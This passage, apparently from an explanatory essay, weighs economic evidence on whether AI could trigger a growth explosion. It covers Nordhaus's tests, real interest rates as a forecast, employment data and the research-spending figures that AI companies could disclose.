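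| Productivity growth is rising | No: total factor productivity grew 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below its 1950s peak | 0.97% a year in the five years to 2025 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century from the critical level | 42% in private business in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had slowly fallen | Li finds that capital has contributed more to growth since 2023, but this is a different measure |
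| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Spending on information technology fell to 3.0% of business income, before most AI data centres |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains | No | In 2024–25, only one of the four industries that use AI most contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic |

The last test is there because official statistics may miss improvements in computers and software. If they do, firms that use this technology should seem to become more productive for no visible reason.

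Nordhaus also found that consumers spent a slightly shrinking share of their money on the products whose prices fell fastest. This reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a mild case of Baumol's cost disease.

The newer evidence supports a singularity no more than the older evidence did. But these tests are designed to detect a slow change across the whole economy, so if there were a sudden software explosion, they could all stay negative until it affected ordinary firms.

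Capital's share of income is the most useful warning sign of them. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Capital's share would take about 80 years to rise that far from 42 percent at the 0.47 points a year he extrapolated. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, labour's share falls by about four points a year. A change nine times as fast as the old trend would be easy to notice within two or three years.

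### Interest rates as a forecast

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to look at what investors expect, using real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the rate has to rise. In the simplest version of the theory,

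real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption

If impatience is 1 percent a year, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. Rates should also rise if investors expect AI to kill everyone, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Low long-term real rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither an explosion nor a catastrophe within the life of the bonds.

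One difficulty is that investors might think an explosion possible but unlikely. Suppose growth will stay at 2 percent for five years and might then rise to 10 percent for the next five. If investors were certain of the rise, the ten-year real interest rate would be almost four percentage points higher. If they gave it a 20 percent chance, the rate would be only about 0.7 points higher, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move it by that much.

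Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down even if GDP is about to grow rapidly. Investors who expect an explosion may be unable to correct the market price, because a bet on long-term rates can lose money for years before it pays off.

High rates are even harder to interpret. The Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) points out that real rates were quite high in the mid-to-late 1990s, when the internet boom raised the return on capital. No growth explosion followed. Some US central bankers now think AI will raise the normal level of interest rates, while others cite AI as a reason to cut rates. A large, lasting rise in long-term real rates would show that investors take fast growth more seriously, but not which model they believe or whether they are right.

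### Signs that fit every model

Much of the news about AI is consistent with all five positions, and investment is the clearest example. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports that AI spending has supported investment and helped to raise growth forecasts in several countries. Estevão (2026) writes in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. But companies would build data centres whether AI led to a sudden explosion, a gradual takeoff or a disappointment.

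A year of faster benchmark gains, like the one METR found at Anthropic, is similarly ambiguous, because either one-time jumps or a feedback loop can produce it.

Job losses among young workers also do little to distinguish the models. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but no strong link to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. Even if AI caused these losses, they would fit every model, because each allows for AI replacing some entry-level office workers.

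One year of strong GDP growth would do little to distinguish the models either. Economists' combined forecast, which doesn't assume rapid AI progress, already gives a 10 percent chance that growth will average more than 4.6 percent in 2025–29. Growth of 15 percent would help distinguish them, unless it followed a deep recession.

### Readings that separate the models

The most informative test of the software loop would be a company that automates nearly all of its research while its supply of chips stops growing. If progress then accelerated over several generations of AI models, diminishing returns and scarce experiments could not be limiting it as much as some people expect. If progress slowed, the case for a software explosion would be much weaker. A company is unlikely to run this test deliberately, but a shortage of chips, power or money could create the same conditions.

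Ord's argument implies that a true singularity needs the time between generations of models to keep shrinking. If AI companies went from releasing a new generation every few months to every few weeks, with gains as large as before, a sudden explosion would become much more plausible. More frequent releases alone would not be evidence of this, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

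For the wider economy, the best test is to compare growth with how much work AI has taken over. Cunningham quotes a finding from GATE that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a total gain of 19 percent from making a third of all tasks free. If AI did a third of today's work and growth was still 3 percent, GATE's path would look wrong. Growth of 15 percent at that point would mean that weak links constrain the economy much less than Jones thinks.

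Firms that adopted AI early can help show whether weak links or slow adoption better explains the small gains so far. If delays in reorganising are the problem, these firms should keep pulling ahead as they redesign their work, and their output of finished products should catch up with the extra code. If weak links are the problem, their gains should level off, and they should spend more and more on the tasks that AI can't do. Researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years, because both explanations predict small gains at the start.

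Christiano's test distinguishes a gradual takeoff from a sudden one by whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, but the result would come very late. The gap between a company's private and public models could provide an earlier warning. If that gap grew from months' to years' worth of ordinary progress while GDP growth stayed near 2 percent, it would be strong evidence against the gradual view.

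### What AI companies could publish

Outsiders can't make several of these comparisons because AI companies keep the data private. The table lists the main figures Cunningham and colleagues ask for and the question each would help answer.

| Data | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | How fast are algorithms improving? |
| Computing power used after the main training run | Does more compute still raise capability as it used to? |
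| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | How fast is human research effort growing? |
| Compute for experiments, by field and year | Do scarce experiments hold research back? |
| Compute for running AI that does research | How much can AI be adding to research? |
| Total research spending, adjusted for prices | Is total research effort growing as fast as the other figures suggest? |
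| Algorithmic efficiency measured on both small and large models | Would progress continue without bigger training runs? |
| AI's results on real training problems, alone and with people | Which parts of research still need people? |
| Spending on data | Is data becoming the limit? |
| Revenue, and how investors respond to better models | Can better AI pay for its own expansion? |

They also want the randomised trials described earlier, in which research teams get different amounts of labour and compute, or AI models of different quality.

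The share of research spending that goes on running AI may be the most revealing single number. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their money efficiently, this share determines how much research effort rises when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

percentage gain in research effort per point = γ × AI's share of research spending

Here γ is the percentage increase in the number of AI copies that would be worth as much as one extra point of quality. Older studies imply that γ is between 15 and 30. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a gain of about 15 percent per point, so companies would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI if γ is 30, and all of them if it is 15.

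Companies don't disclose the actual share. If it were 10 percent, the loop would be far below the threshold on this calculation, even if staff were impressed with their tools. But the estimates of γ combine two separate studies of older models, and a company whose AI has just improved may not have had time to adjust its spending.

Spending shares also affect estimates of the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort (both on a logarithmic scale). Cunningham and colleagues calculate research effort by weighting each input by its share of spending. If staff double each year, experimental compute triples, and the compute for AI researchers grows tenfold, then total effort grows 3.2-fold when their shares are a third, a half and a sixth, and 3.9-fold when the shares are equal. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, the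 return to research is 1.08 with the unequal shares and 0.92 with the equal ones.

Laboratory data can't show what happens to output in the rest of the economy, so Cunningham and colleagues want records of which tasks firms use AI for, linked to how much those firms produce as AI improves. Researchers could then compare early adopters with later ones, and see whether a better model helps more in firms that have already reorganised than in those that have not.
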